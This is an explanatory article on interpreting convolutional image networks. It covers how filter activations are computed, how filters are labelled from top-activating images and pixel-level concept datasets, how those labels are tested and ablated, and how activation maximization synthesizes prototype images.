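# Convolutional filter activations and prototype-based explanations of image networks

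## Filters, activations and network-centric explanation

A convolutional neural network, used mostly on images, has layers that slide small grids of learned weights, called filters, across their input. An image classifier of this kind contains hundreds or thousands of filters. Training sets their weights through many small adjustments that reduce the classifier's errors on labelled photographs. Engineers don't choose which patterns the filters respond to, so researchers have to investigate after training. Some try to find the pattern that drives each filter. Others explain a classifier's decisions by resemblance to prototypes, which are representative image parts. For example, a photograph might be classified as a blue jay because its wing resembles the wing in a training image of a blue jay.

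The idea that a filter represents one pattern is as old as the convolutional network. In *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, Hadji and Wildes (2018) name the Neocognitron, which Kunihiko Fukushima published in 1980, as the earliest such network. Its learning rule made filters represent particular patterns. For each new stimulus, the algorithm chose the cells that responded most as representatives of that type of stimulus and strengthened their connections. Later networks, including Yann LeCun's LeNet of 1998 and the classifiers that spread after 2012, instead set their filters by backpropagation, which computes how each weight affects the classification error and adjusts the weight to reduce it. Backpropagation does not require a filter to respond to a single pattern, or to one that has a name.

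### From pixels to class scores

The filter [−1, 1; −1, 1] has two rows and two columns, with the semicolon separating the rows. Applying it to a patch of a grey image means multiplying each weight by the pixel beneath it and adding the products. The patch [0, 5; 0, 5], which is dark on the left and bright on the right, gives (−1 × 0) + (1 × 5) + (−1 × 0) + (1 × 5) = 10. A uniform patch of fives gives −5 + 5 − 5 + 5 = 0, as does a uniform patch of any other shade. The mirrored patch [5, 0; 5, 0] gives −10. So this filter measures vertical edges whose bright side is on the right.

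Most networks then apply the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the filter's activation at that position. After ReLU, the mirrored edge and the blank wall both become 0, and distinguishing them requires another filter with the signs reversed.

Now slide the filter over a 4 × 4 image in which every row reads 0, 0, 5, 5. It fits at three positions across and three down, and each row of outputs reads 0, 10, 0. These nine numbers, in their spatial layout, are the filter's channel. A layer with D filters produces D channels, and stacked together they form the layer's feature map Z, a block of H × W × D activations. (Many papers use "feature map" for a single channel, and "unit" or "neuron" for either a channel or one activation in it.) For a filter that moves one step at a time, the general rule is

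Z[h, w, k] = ReLU( bₖ + Σ Fₖ[i, j, c] · X[h + i, w + j, c] )

where X is the layer's input, Fₖ holds the weights of filter k, bₖ is a learned constant, and the sum runs over the filter's rows i, its columns j and the input channels c. A colour image has three input channels. A deeper layer has as many as the layer before it has filters.

In the example, a first-layer activation depends on a 2 × 2 block of pixels, called its receptive field. Suppose the network then replaces each non-overlapping 2 × 2 block of outputs with one number, a step known as pooling, and applies a second layer of 2 × 2 filters. An activation in that second layer depends on 5 × 5 pixels. Receptive fields keep growing in later layers, which is why early layers are usually described as responding to edges, later ones to parts of objects and the last ones to whole objects.

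In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues studied a near copy of AlexNet (the network that made the approach popular in 2012) trained on the thousand classes of the ImageNet photograph collection. Its fifth convolutional layer turns a 227 × 227 image into 256 channels of 13 × 13, or 43,264 activations. The researchers watched these change live as they moved in front of a webcam. Channel 151 responded to the faces of humans, a cat and lions, despite changes in scale, pose and lighting. ImageNet has no class for faces, but the researchers suggest that a face gives later layers useful partial evidence for some other class.

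The two common forms of pooling are maximum pooling, which keeps the largest activation in a region, and average pooling, which keeps the mean. Over the whole 3 × 3 channel above, the maximum is 10 and the mean is 3.33. If the edge were so short that only one position responded, the maximum would still be 10, but the mean would drop to 1.11. The maximum depends only on the strongest match, whereas the mean also depends on how much of the image matches. Hadji and Wildes report a theoretical analysis that favours the maximum when activations are sparse, as they tend to be after ReLU. However, many networks take the mean over all positions just before classification, because the alternative, several fully connected layers, needs so many parameters that it easily overfits.

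That last step matters most for what follows, and the notation for it comes from Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025), in *EPIC*. Average each channel of the last feature map Z over its H × W positions. This gives a pooled vector v with D entries, one per filter. Multiply v by a matrix A with one row per class and one column per channel. The product Av holds the class scores, and a function named softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. Pooling and matrix together make up the classification head. Written out, the score of class n is

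(Av)ₙ = A[n, 1] · v₁ + A[n, 2] · v₂ + … + A[n, D] · v_D

so every score splits exactly into one contribution per filter. If the edge filter from the example sat in the last layer, with a pooled value of 3.33 and a weight of 0.6 for the class "zebra", it would add 2 points to that class. With a weight of −0.3 for "polar bear" it would take 1 point away there, and with a weight of 0 for "teapot" its activity would make no difference to the teapot score at all. How active a filter is and how relevant it is to a given output are separate quantities.

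Because a mean is a sum over positions, each contribution also splits by position. Adding up A[n, k] · Z[h, w, k] over all channels shows where in the image the evidence for class n lies. This heatmap method is called class activation mapping, and Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) count it among the classic ways of explaining a single prediction in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*. The split is exact only with this kind of head. In AlexNet, further layers with their own ReLUs come between the last convolutional layer and the scores, so the contribution of channel 151 to "Egyptian cat" is not a single product.

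### Why the weights of deeper filters do not make a picture

Displaying a first-layer filter's weights as an image is an easy way to find out what the filter responds to. The weights have the same shape as an image patch (rows by columns by red, green and blue), so rescaling them to the range of a screen gives a small picture. Among all patches with the same sum of squared pixel values, the one that gives the largest output is proportional to the weights. The edge filter's best patch therefore has the form [−a, a; −a, a]. Pixel values can be negative after preprocessing. Yosinski and colleagues, for instance, subtract the average ImageNet image from every input. The patch [0, 5; 0, 5] is the sum of a uniform grey of 2.5 and [−2.5, 2.5; −2.5, 2.5]. The grey contributes 0 to the filter's output, and the second part contributes the whole 10.

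This breaks down deeper in the network, first because of size. A 3 × 3 filter with 256 input channels has 2,304 weights, 256 at each of nine positions, but a pixel on a screen can show only three values. One could print 256 small grids instead, but each would hold weights on the output of another filter, and a weight of 0.8 on channel 17 is uninformative to anyone who doesn't already know what channel 17 responds to. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares this to reverse engineering a compiled program, where the instructions are visible but the variable names are missing. The paper also describes a shortcut, which is to compress the input channels to three by matrix factorization and show those as colours. The resulting pictures have tidy spatial structure but, according to the paper, reveal little about what the weights do in the larger model.

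ReLU is the other obstacle. Without it, successive layers would collapse into one weighted sum of pixels, and the combined weights could be drawn like those of a first-layer filter. But because of ReLU, the combined weights can badly misrepresent what a filter responds to. Suppose one filter is [−1, 1; −1, 1], a second is [1, −1; 1, −1], and a deeper filter adds their activations. The deeper filter gives 10 on a vertical edge of either direction. Adding up the weights without the ReLUs gives [0, 0; 0, 0], a blank picture, even though the filter responds to both edges. Voss and colleagues found this problem in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. Some of its filters respond to a boundary between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. Multiplying out their weights over two layers suggests that fine texture has no effect on them, because excitation in one case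 cancels inhibition in the other.

### With a dataset or without one

To learn what a deep filter responds to, researchers mostly have to work through inputs, and Yosinski and colleagues group the methods by where those inputs come from. Dataset-centric methods need both the trained network and data to run through it. The simplest one displays the training or test images on which a filter's activation is highest. Network-centric methods need only the trained network. The standard example starts from an arbitrary image and changes it step by step to increase the chosen activation, producing a synthetic prototype. By this definition, looking at first-layer weights is also network-centric. Later papers often keep the division but change the names. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), for example, uses the terms "dataset-based" approaches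 and "feature synthesis".

The weakness of using a dataset is that the answer depends on the dataset chosen. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons* gives the example of a filter whose strongly activating images all show an aeroplane against the sky. The images alone are not enough to tell whether the filter responds to aeroplanes or only to aeroplanes in the sky. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of methods for interpreting the inside of networks, lists the diversity of the examples and the quality of the labels as limits on all methods of this type. Channel 151 illustrates the first limit. If the researchers had searched a collection without people or animals, they would have found different top images and, quite possibly, given the channel a different name.

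Generating images by optimization removes the dependence on a dataset, but unconstrained optimization tends to produce images that do not look like photographs. Researchers therefore add constraints that push the result towards natural-looking images. These constraints are assumptions about what images look like, and those assumptions come from having seen images, so the method is less independent of data than its definition suggests.

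*Modeling Latent Attention Within Neural Networks* (2017) claims that dataset-centric methods have the advantage of working on any architecture, because they can treat the network as a black box. This is true for explaining whole predictions but doesn't help much with filters, since recording a filter's activations requires access to the network's internals. Hadji and Wildes find network-centric approaches more promising, partly because of a result about deconvolution, a dataset-centric technique that projects a strong activation back to the pixels through the network's own filters. When researchers replaced the activation with random noise, the projected picture hardly changed, so much of what it showed came from the filters used in the projection. Hadji and Wildes think neither family provides an objective test, because both rely on a person to look at an image and decide what it shows.

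### Explaining a network and explaining a prediction

"Network-centric" is also used more loosely. *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) distinguishes network-centric methods, which display a network's structure, from example-centric methods, which explain how the network arrives at its prediction for a particular input. This distinction depends on what a method explains, not on whether it uses data.

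That contrast is more commonly described as global versus local explanation. *SIC* (2025), a paper on an interpretable image classifier, illustrates global explanation with logistic regression, where the coefficients describe how each feature influences the prediction in every case. A local explanation of the same model would list what each feature added to the score in one case. Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas (2023), in *FICNN*, complain that terms are used inconsistently. They would reserve "interpretation" for finding out what a model has learned and "explanation" for justifying one prediction, but most of the literature uses the two words interchangeably. Wan and colleagues use "local" and "global" and add a semi-local level for what a network does with a whole class or concept. They count explanations of single neurons as global, along with explanations of the entire model. A description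 of one filter is global in the sense that it should hold for all images, although it covers only one of the network's thousands of filters.

A method can be network-centric in the broad sense without being so in the strict sense. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks by Tagging Filters* (2021) presents a method that runs labelled images through a network, scales the activations within each layer to between 0 and 1, averages them for each filter over all images of a class, and uses these averages to tag the filter with class labels. The tags describe the filter's role across images, so the method explains the network rather than a single prediction. But it needs a dataset, which makes it dataset-centric in Yosinski and colleagues' terms. Methods that need no dataset rarely explain a single prediction, because without an input image there is no prediction to explain. From here on, "network-centric"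 by itself means explaining the network as a whole, and "network-centric in the strict sense" means doing so without a dataset.

In the broad sense, part of the explanation is already available for any network with the head described above. Softmax applied to Av is a logistic regression with several classes, so the matrix A is a global explanation of the head, as *SIC* describes, and the products A[n, k] · vₖ for one image are a local one. But the features have no meaning attached, because the columns of A correspond to numbered channels rather than named variables such as blood pressure and age. Borycki and colleagues propose treating each channel of the last feature map as a prototype, represented by the training images that activate it most. They add that in an ordinarily trained network those images often seem unrelated.

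The pattern a filter responds to can serve as a prototype that explains the network's decisions only if a person can recognise the pattern and the filter's response to it changes the class score.

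## Reading a filter from the images that activate it

The claim that a filter detects aeroplanes has three parts: aeroplanes activate the filter, little else does, and the network uses the response to classify images. Any of these can fail while the others hold. A filter that responds to polished metal responds to both aeroplanes and cutlery. A filter that responds only to propellers misses most jets. A filter that responds to every aeroplane and nothing else could still have a weight near zero for every class.

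The usual evidence for what a filter detects is a page of top-activating images, the real images (or crops of them) in a dataset that activate the filter most strongly. If they all show aeroplanes, the filter's strongest responses come from aeroplanes. The page doesn't show how many other aeroplanes leave the filter inactive, or whether later layers use the response.

### Ranking and cropping

To find the top images, researchers run a dataset through the network, reduce the filter's channel to one number per image and sort the images by that number. If the number is the maximum activation, they can trace its position back through the layers to its receptive field, which is the part of the image to crop. *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* (Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues, 2017) reports that in VGG-M, a classifier with five convolutional layers, these crops grow from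 7 × 7 pixels in the first layer to 139 × 139 in the fifth. Rafegas and colleagues kept at most 100 crops per filter, all with at least 70% of the filter's highest activation, and averaged them, giving stronger crops more weight. Some filters gave a sharp average, such as a dog's face, while others gave a blur because their top crops had little in common.

The class labels of the same crops can be used to calculate an index of how specialised the filter is. With N crops, let M be the smallest number of classes that together account for a preset share of the total activation. The index is (N − M)/(N − 1). For 100 crops, it is 1 if one class is enough and 60/99 ≈ 0.61 if it takes 40 classes.

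A crop only roughly locates whatever triggered the filter. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) point out in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* that the receptive field in the fifth layer of AlexNet covers most of an object, and the trigger may lie well away from the centre. They used the receptive fields as detection boxes for object parts and scored them by average precision, which rewards finding many instances with few false alarms. The best single filter for each part scored 6.1 out of 100 on average. Fitting a correction to the position and shape of the boxes for each pair of filter and part raised the average to 19.0.

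What a filter appears to detect also depends on whether images are ranked by the channel's maximum or its mean. Suppose a filter produces a 3 × 3 channel. For a photograph of a bird, the channel is 9 at the eye and 0 at the other eight positions. For a photograph of gravel, it is 4 everywhere. The bird has the higher maximum (9 against 4), but the gravel has the higher mean (4 against 1), so someone might call this an eye filter or a gravel filter depending on which ranking they use. If the classification head averages each channel, this filter contributes four times as much for the gravel as for the bird, so the ranking by mean is closer to what affects the class scores.

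Pooling also influences which patterns filters learn. Guo and Farrell (2025) explain in *LMPNet for Weakly-supervised Keypoint Discovery* that average pooling sends the same training signal to every position, which encourages patterns that fill the image. Maximum pooling sends a signal only to the strongest position, so it doesn't discourage the pattern elsewhere. Guo and Farrell therefore subtract a small fraction of the other activations to favour patterns that occur once, such as a beak.

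### Scoring a filter against labelled pixels

To avoid relying on a person's reading of the top images, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used a dataset called Broden, which labels 1,197 visual concepts (objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials and colours), mostly pixel by pixel. For each filter, the procedure is:

1. Record the activation at every position in every image, and find the threshold that only 0.5% of these values exceed.
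2. Enlarge each channel to the size of the label mask by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps with weighted averages of neighbouring values.
3. Mark every pixel where the enlarged channel reaches the threshold.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled, and divide by the pixels that are marked, labelled or both. The counts run over the whole dataset (leaving out images with no labels of the relevant category). The result is the intersection over union, or IoU.
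5. Give the filter the concept with the highest IoU, and call the filter a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

For example, a filter might be scored for the concept "lamp" on three images. In the first, the procedure marks 40 pixels, the lamp covers 60, and 30 pixels are in both sets, so the union is 40 + 60 − 30 = 70. In the second, there is no lamp, but the procedure marks 10 pixels. In the third, a lamp covers 20 pixels and the procedure marks none. The IoU over all three images is 30 / (70 + 10 + 20) = 0.30. The wrongly marked pixels in the second image and the missed lamp in the third both lower the score, so IoU tests the first two parts of the claim together.

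A cut-off of 0.04 looks very lenient next to that example. According to the paper, changing it alters how many filters count as detectors but not how networks compare. Scores are so low partly because the strict activation threshold marks only 0.5% of positions, which in a 13 × 13 channel is less than one position per image on average. If a concept covers 12.5% of all pixels and every marked pixel falls inside it, the IoU is still only about 0.005 / 0.125 = 0.04. A concept that covers more of the images than this can hardly pass, however well the filter tracks it.

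Gurkan, Arica and Yarman Vural (2025) raise the related objection that high thresholds discard most of the activated area, and they also object to giving each filter a single label. Their alternative, Concept-Aware Explainability, averages the filter's activation inside each concept's region with no threshold, then ranks the concepts for every filter and the filters for every concept. This average ignores activation outside the region, so a filter that is active everywhere scores well on every concept. Requiring a match in both rankings reduces this problem.

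Bau and colleagues checked their labels with crowd workers, who saw 15 strongly activating patches per filter and judged whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, 194 of 256 filters had a human-written description that the workers accepted. For those filters, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels, and a second group accepted 91% of the human-written descriptions. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden has too few colours and textures to describe what early filters respond to. A filter whose pattern is missing from the label set gets a low score or a misleading name. Randomly mixing the channels of the last layer left 80% fewer matched concepts, so the labels depend on the particular filters the network learned.

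A second study, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), tested one label much more thoroughly. The researchers dissected VGG-16, a deeper classifier trained on 365 types of scene. They loosened the threshold to 1% and took the concept masks from a segmentation network instead of human annotators. Filter 150 in the last convolutional layer matched "airplane" with an IoU of 0.09, even though the training labels included airfields and hangars but no aeroplanes. The researchers then tested the filter on ImageNet photographs, which the network had not seen in training. A simple cut-off on the filter's maximum activation separated the two aeroplane classes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. So a filter with low pixel overlap can still be a fairly good detector for whole images.

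### Classes and object parts as labels

FilTag, the method in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks by Tagging Filters*, uses the class labels already in any classifier's training set, so it doesn't need expensive pixel labels. For each class, it ranks the filters in a layer by mean activation and attaches the class name to either the top k filters or the top fraction q. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 with k = 1, filter 288 received the tags "goldfinch", "toucan" and "European fire salamander". The researchers infer that it responds to black and yellow patterns. Another filter received "table lamp", "lampshade" and "yurt", which share a trapezoid shape.

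The tag itself doesn't establish these inferences. It means that the filter is among the most active for a class, but the class may not be among the filter's strongest triggers. A filter that is active on most images will get many tags. With the fraction q set to 25%, each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes tags a quarter of the filters, so the average filter has 250 tags, too many to read a pattern from. The tags still carry real information about the class. At this setting, the correct class was among the 50 most frequent tags of an image's active filters 80% of the time, compared with about 5% by chance. The paper also notes that class labels cannot describe ears, wings or legs.

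Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues tested whether filters respond to object parts, as many people expect, in a version of AlexNet trained further for object detection. They used 105 kinds of part that annotators had outlined across 16 object classes. They counted each local peak in a filter's channel as a detection, with the corrected boxes described above, and used a search algorithm to choose the best combination of filters for each part. Even with corrected boxes and combined filters, only 34 of the 105 parts reached an average precision of 30. A single filter reached 58.2 for people's heads, while the best combination for horses' ears reached 6.6. Large parts were detected better than small ones, with exceptions such as bicycle wheels, which are small but important for recognising the object.

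When the researchers ignored false alarms and required only that a combination find more than half of a part's instances, the count rose from 34 parts to 71. So for many parts, the filters respond to the part but also to many other things.

Starting from the filters gave an even lower figure. For each of the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer and each object class, an annotator looked at the ten images that activated the filter most and named a concept if at least seven of them shared it. On average, 7% of the filters matched a part of the object, 3% background such as grass, and 10% something else, often a colour or texture. Most matched nothing the annotators could identify. One filter responded to wheels in images of cars, legs in images of cows and paws in images of cats, so its label depended on the class.

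### Labels in words

Newer methods drop the fixed list of classes or parts and describe filters in ordinary language. Guo, Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Interpretation via Fine-Grained Textual Summarization*, took phrases such as "orange beak" from captions of bird photographs. A phrase scores highly for a filter if the images whose captions contain it activate the filter strongly, with extra weight for rarer phrases. The score gives equal credit to every phrase attached to an image, wherever in the image the filter is active. Over many photographs, phrases that match by accident mostly end up with low scores, but if all the yellow-headed birds in a dataset also had black feet, the method could not tell which of the two features activated the filter. The method can also give one filter several good labels, such as "blue head" and "black head". The researchers then use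 other filters to decide between them. If this filter is active but one that responds only to blue heads is not, the head is probably black.

MILAN, which Evan Hernandez and colleagues published in 2022, generates a phrase describing the image regions that activate a filter most. CLIP-Dissect (2023) uses CLIP, a separate network that turns images and texts into comparable vectors. As Gurkan and colleagues describe it, the method multiplies image vectors by concept vectors to measure how well each concept fits each image, then uses the resulting table to find the concept most similar to each filter. The method needs no pixel labels, but the concept it assigns to a filter depends on a second network that is itself hard to interpret, so a mistake by CLIP can be mistaken for a property of the filter.

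### Testing a label beyond the top images

The ten images that activate a filter most strongly are 0.02% of a 50,000-image validation set, and they show only the extreme end of the filter's response. The class scores of ordinary photographs depend on activations in the filter's usual range. For example, a filter's top ten images might all show dogs, with activations near 20, while the filter also reaches 6 on carpets, blankets and long grass. The label "dog" would then fit all ten images but be wrong for most photographs that activate the filter.

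Guo and Farrell displayed images from the whole range of a filter's activations, strongest to weakest, for a sample of filters. Images with stronger activations were more likely to contain the filter's apparent pattern. Many filters responded to several patterns, and those with a low maximum activation tended to respond to noise. Guo and Farrell judged the images by eye without counting, but Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues give counts. They found a matching filter for 59 of 105 annotated parts when they used the ten top images per class, and for 34 when they used every instance in the dataset. Part of the drop arose because the second test also required accurate boxes. The researchers suggest that earlier reports of part detectors were more enthusiastic because they were based on a few strong activations.

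In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, the most systematic check on how people test labels, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) argue that a label should predict which inputs activate a filter and which do not. Perhaps the most common test is to show people the images that activate the filter most and ask whether the label fits, which measures only the share of activating images that contain the concept. Their example is a filter active on pets, tested on six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

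| Label | Share of activating images that fit the label | Share of images fitting the label that activate the filter | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first measure, which the paper calls recall, cannot separate "pet" from "animal". The second, precision, cannot separate "pet" from "dog" or "cat". Only the IoU picks out the correct label. (The paper treats the label as a prediction of the filter's activity. Studies that treat the filter as a detector of the concept use the two names the other way round.)

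Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests for 18 measures of label quality. The first randomly removes half of the images that count as containing the concept, which makes the label too narrow. The second randomly adds images until the number doubles, which makes the label too broad. A good measure should give the altered label a lower score. They ran the tests on vision models, language models and simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. Recall never dropped when they broadened the label. Five measures passed every test: IoU, the F1-score, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Network Dissection's use of IoU is therefore sound, but the crowd workers' check on its labels had the same weakness as all tests on top images.

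Most failures come from rare concepts. If a filter is active on one image in 10,000 and its label is perfect, broadening the label to cover twice as many images lowers the accuracy only from 1 to 0.9999. Mixing top images with random ones doesn't solve the problem. Correlation passes the broad-label test on a uniform sample but fails it when half of the sample consists of top images. Tests that generate new images from the label have the opposite bias, favouring labels that are too narrow.

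The researchers also compared the measures on neurons whose function they knew, such as those in the final layer, where training assigns each neuron to a class. Correlation was best at separating correct labels from wrong ones, with an average score of 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.67 for recall. A hidden filter has no correct label to compare against, and passing the two tests is only a minimum requirement for a measure, according to the paper. A high score is therefore good evidence that a label predicts the filter's activity, but it doesn't prove that no better label exists.

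### Switching filters off

Even a perfect label doesn't show whether the network uses the filter. Ablation tests this directly by setting the filter's output to zero and measuring what changes. If the filter is in the last layer before a head that averages each channel, ablation lowers the score of class n by exactly A[n, k] · vₖ. Whether the predicted class changes depends on how far the top class's score was above the others.

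Early results suggested that specialised filters were not especially important. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) measured specialisation over the whole test set, using an index that is 0 for a filter equally active on all classes and 1 for a filter active on only one. The index poorly predicted how much overall accuracy fell when a filter was ablated, and the paper warned that studying highly selective filters might be misleading.

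Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed the result but also measured accuracy on individual classes. In an AlexNet trained on 365 types of scene, they removed a filter whose top images showed beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. The overall figure barely changes because a 23-point drop in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points. For more than half of the filters in the last convolutional layer, removing the filter lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Taking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the effect somewhat, since a few classes will lose accuracy by chance. But chance would not explain why the classes that lose accuracy match the filter's top images so well. Removing a filter for waterfalls,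 for example, lowered accuracy on waterfalls, fountains and hot springs.

A small drop doesn't prove that a filter is unused. If two filters both respond to snow, the network may still recognise a ski resort after losing either one. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that such studies could conflict because they rely on single-filter ablation. It adds that ablation can show whether a trained network relies on selective filters, but not whether the network needed to learn them.

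Removing filters in groups reduces the problem of redundancy. The 2020 study by Bau and colleagues tested how well a VGG-16 scene classifier could tell ski resorts from other scenes, where chance is 50%. The four filters that mattered most for ski resorts were labeled snow, mountain, house and tree. Removing those four lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all classes barely changed. When only those 20 were kept and the other 492 were removed, ski resort accuracy was still 77.7%. The labels and the removal results came from separate procedures, so their agreement on snow and mountains is much better evidence than either would be alone.

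Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found a similar concentration in AlexNet. On average, only 9 of the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer clearly affected the score of a given object class. Removing those 9 lowered the average class score of 69.2 by 48.6, while removing all the other filters lowered it by 28.8. Of the influential filters, 40% matched an object part, compared with 7% of all filters. Another 18% matched no concept the annotators could identify, so the network also relies on filters whose top images have no obvious meaning.

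## Synthesizing the input a filter prefers

Top-activating images could not show whether the aeroplane filter also needed the sky, because they all included it. A synthetic prototype doesn't depend on the available photographs. The usual way to produce one is activation maximization, which Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009. Most papers call it feature visualization.

### Climbing the gradient

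Let a(x) be the quantity to maximize for an image x, such as the filter's activation at one position or the mean of its channel. Extreme pixel values could raise a(x) without revealing anything new about the pattern, so the objective includes a penalty, known as a regularizer. A simple version is

a(x) − λ‖x‖²

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The algorithm is:

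1. Fill x with random noise.
2. Run x through the trained network and record a(x).
3. Use backpropagation to compute the gradient g, which gives the effect on a(x) of a small change in each pixel. The network's weights stay fixed.
4. Replace x with x + η(g − 2λx), where η is a small step size. The term −2λx comes from the penalty and pulls every pixel back towards zero.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps.

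*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) lists the step size and the number of steps as choices the researcher must make. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), the source of the most widely used method, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert took 2,560 steps per image. They noticed that their images kept improving with exponentially more steps, so the search had not reached a peak after 2,560.

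For a single linear filter, one can find the optimum by hand. Without ReLU, the edge filter w = [−1, 1; −1, 1] has activation w·x, so the objective is w·x − λ‖x‖². Its gradient, w − 2λx, is zero only at x = w/(2λ). With λ = 0.1, that is 5w, or [−5, 5; −5, 5]. Starting from a blank patch with η = 1, the algorithm produces w, then 1.8w, then 2.44w, and converges to 5w. The synthetic prototype of a first-layer filter is therefore a rescaled copy of the filter, which shows the same pattern as a plot of its weights, and λ affects only the contrast.

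With one more layer, the objective can have more than one peak. The deeper filter discussed earlier, which adds the ReLU outputs of the edge filter and its mirror image, has activation |w·x|, so its objective has two equally high peaks, at w/(2λ) and −w/(2λ). Gradient ascent reaches whichever peak the starting noise resembles more. A single run therefore shows only half of what activates the filter, though this is still better than the blank picture we got by multiplying out the weights.

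The same procedure works for a whole class. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, maximize log p(class | x) − λ‖x‖², where p is the softmax probability, and call the solution a prototype of the class. This penalty produces prototypes that are mostly grey, with a few edges and patches of colour in strategic places. Here "prototype" means an image that represents what the network has learned about a class, not one that the network compares photographs with.

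The choice between maximizing a class's probability and maximizing its score also matters. Suppose there are only two classes and both have a score of 2, so each has a probability of 0.5. Lowering the rival's score to 0 raises the first class's probability to 0.88, although the image contains no more evidence for that class. Olah and colleagues got better pictures by maximizing the score. They mention the standard explanation, that a class's probability can be raised by lowering the scores of other classes, but add that the softmax may just make the optimization harder.

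### Why deep filters produce noise

Without further constraints, the algorithm usually turns up an image full of fine, meaningless patterns when applied to a deep filter, and the filter responds very strongly to them. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports the same artifacts in images optimized for directions in a network's feature space. The patterns resemble those in adversarial examples, which are images altered, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier fail.

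The result looks like noise partly because an image has so many pixels. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values. If a tiny change to each value in the right direction raises the activation by 0.001, and the effects add up, changing all of them raises it by about 150. A person would see only faint noise. Drawing a recognisable eye requires thousands of pixels to change together, and the objective doesn't favour an eye over noise that produces the same activation.

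Olah and colleagues say nobody fully understands these patterns, but they trace some of them to pooling and filters that move more than one pixel at a time. A filter three pixels wide that moves in steps of two covers every second pixel twice and the others once. This makes the gradient systematically larger at some pixels than at their neighbours, which leaves a checkerboard in the image.

### Making the pictures recognisable

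Penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurring the image after every step, reduces fine detail directly. Both methods also weaken real edges, which many filters respond to.

A gentler method is to transform the image randomly before each step. Olah and colleagues shift it by up to 16 pixels, rescale it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and shift it again by up to 8 pixels. A checkerboard that depends on exact alignment with the network's grid loses its effect when the image moves by one pixel, but an eye remains recognizable. Over many steps, only patterns that still activate the filter after these transformations accumulate.

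Olah and colleagues also have the algorithm adjust waves instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to fine stripes, and the algorithm can adjust the strength of each one. They first scale the waves to give every frequency equal energy. If a wave's strength in the image is s times the number being adjusted, one step changes that strength by ηs²g instead of ηg, where η is the step size and g is the gradient with respect to the wave's strength. A wave with ten times the scale therefore grows 100 times as fast for the same gradient. Broad waves carry most of the energy in photographs, so they get larger scales and the picture develops broad shapes before fine stripes. The objective keeps the same maxima, but the algorithm may reach a different one. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether their method mainly speeds up the search or also acts as a regularizer.

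The recipe also corrects for correlations between colours, which Olah and colleagues measured on the training set, so even this fairly mild method isn't strictly network-centric. *Probing the Probes* still used the same approach eight years later.

Montavon and colleagues replace the penalty with a second model, trained on real images, that estimates p(x), the probability of an image x. They then maximize log p(class | x) + log p(x). By Bayes' rule, this sum equals log p(x | class) plus a constant, so the image that maximizes it is the most probable image of that class, provided both models are accurate.

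Estimating p(x) for photographs is hard, so others use a generator, a network g that turns a short list of numbers z into a realistic image. The search then runs over z:

max log p(class | g(z)) − λ‖z‖²

Using a generator limits the algorithm to images that the generator can produce. These images look the most like photographs, but much of their realism comes from the generator.

### Whose picture is it?

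Montavon and colleagues compared the three approaches on a small classifier of handwritten digits. The simple penalty gave blurry prototypes, while the probability model and the generator gave sharp, realistic digits. The classifier assigned all the prototypes to the right class with full certainty. The sharpness therefore made no difference to the classifier's output and is not evidence of what the classifier had learned.

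Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) state the objection mathematically in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. Maximizing a(x) − λR(x) for any regularizer R is the same as finding the peak of exp(a(x)) · exp(−λR(x)). The second factor acts as an assumption about which images are probable, whether or not the researcher intended one. With R(x) = ‖x‖², the assumption is that images cluster around plain grey. The resulting image is a compromise between what activates the filter and what the regularizer penalizes least, and it doesn't show which parts came from which.

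Suppose the generator used to synthesize an input for the aeroplane filter has learned from photographs in which every aeroplane is in the sky. Its picture will include sky even if the filter ignores sky. Optimization is meant to separate what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it, but a strong enough prior makes the two hard to distinguish again. With a weak prior, the search may end at images so unlike photographs that they reveal little about the filter's usual behaviour.

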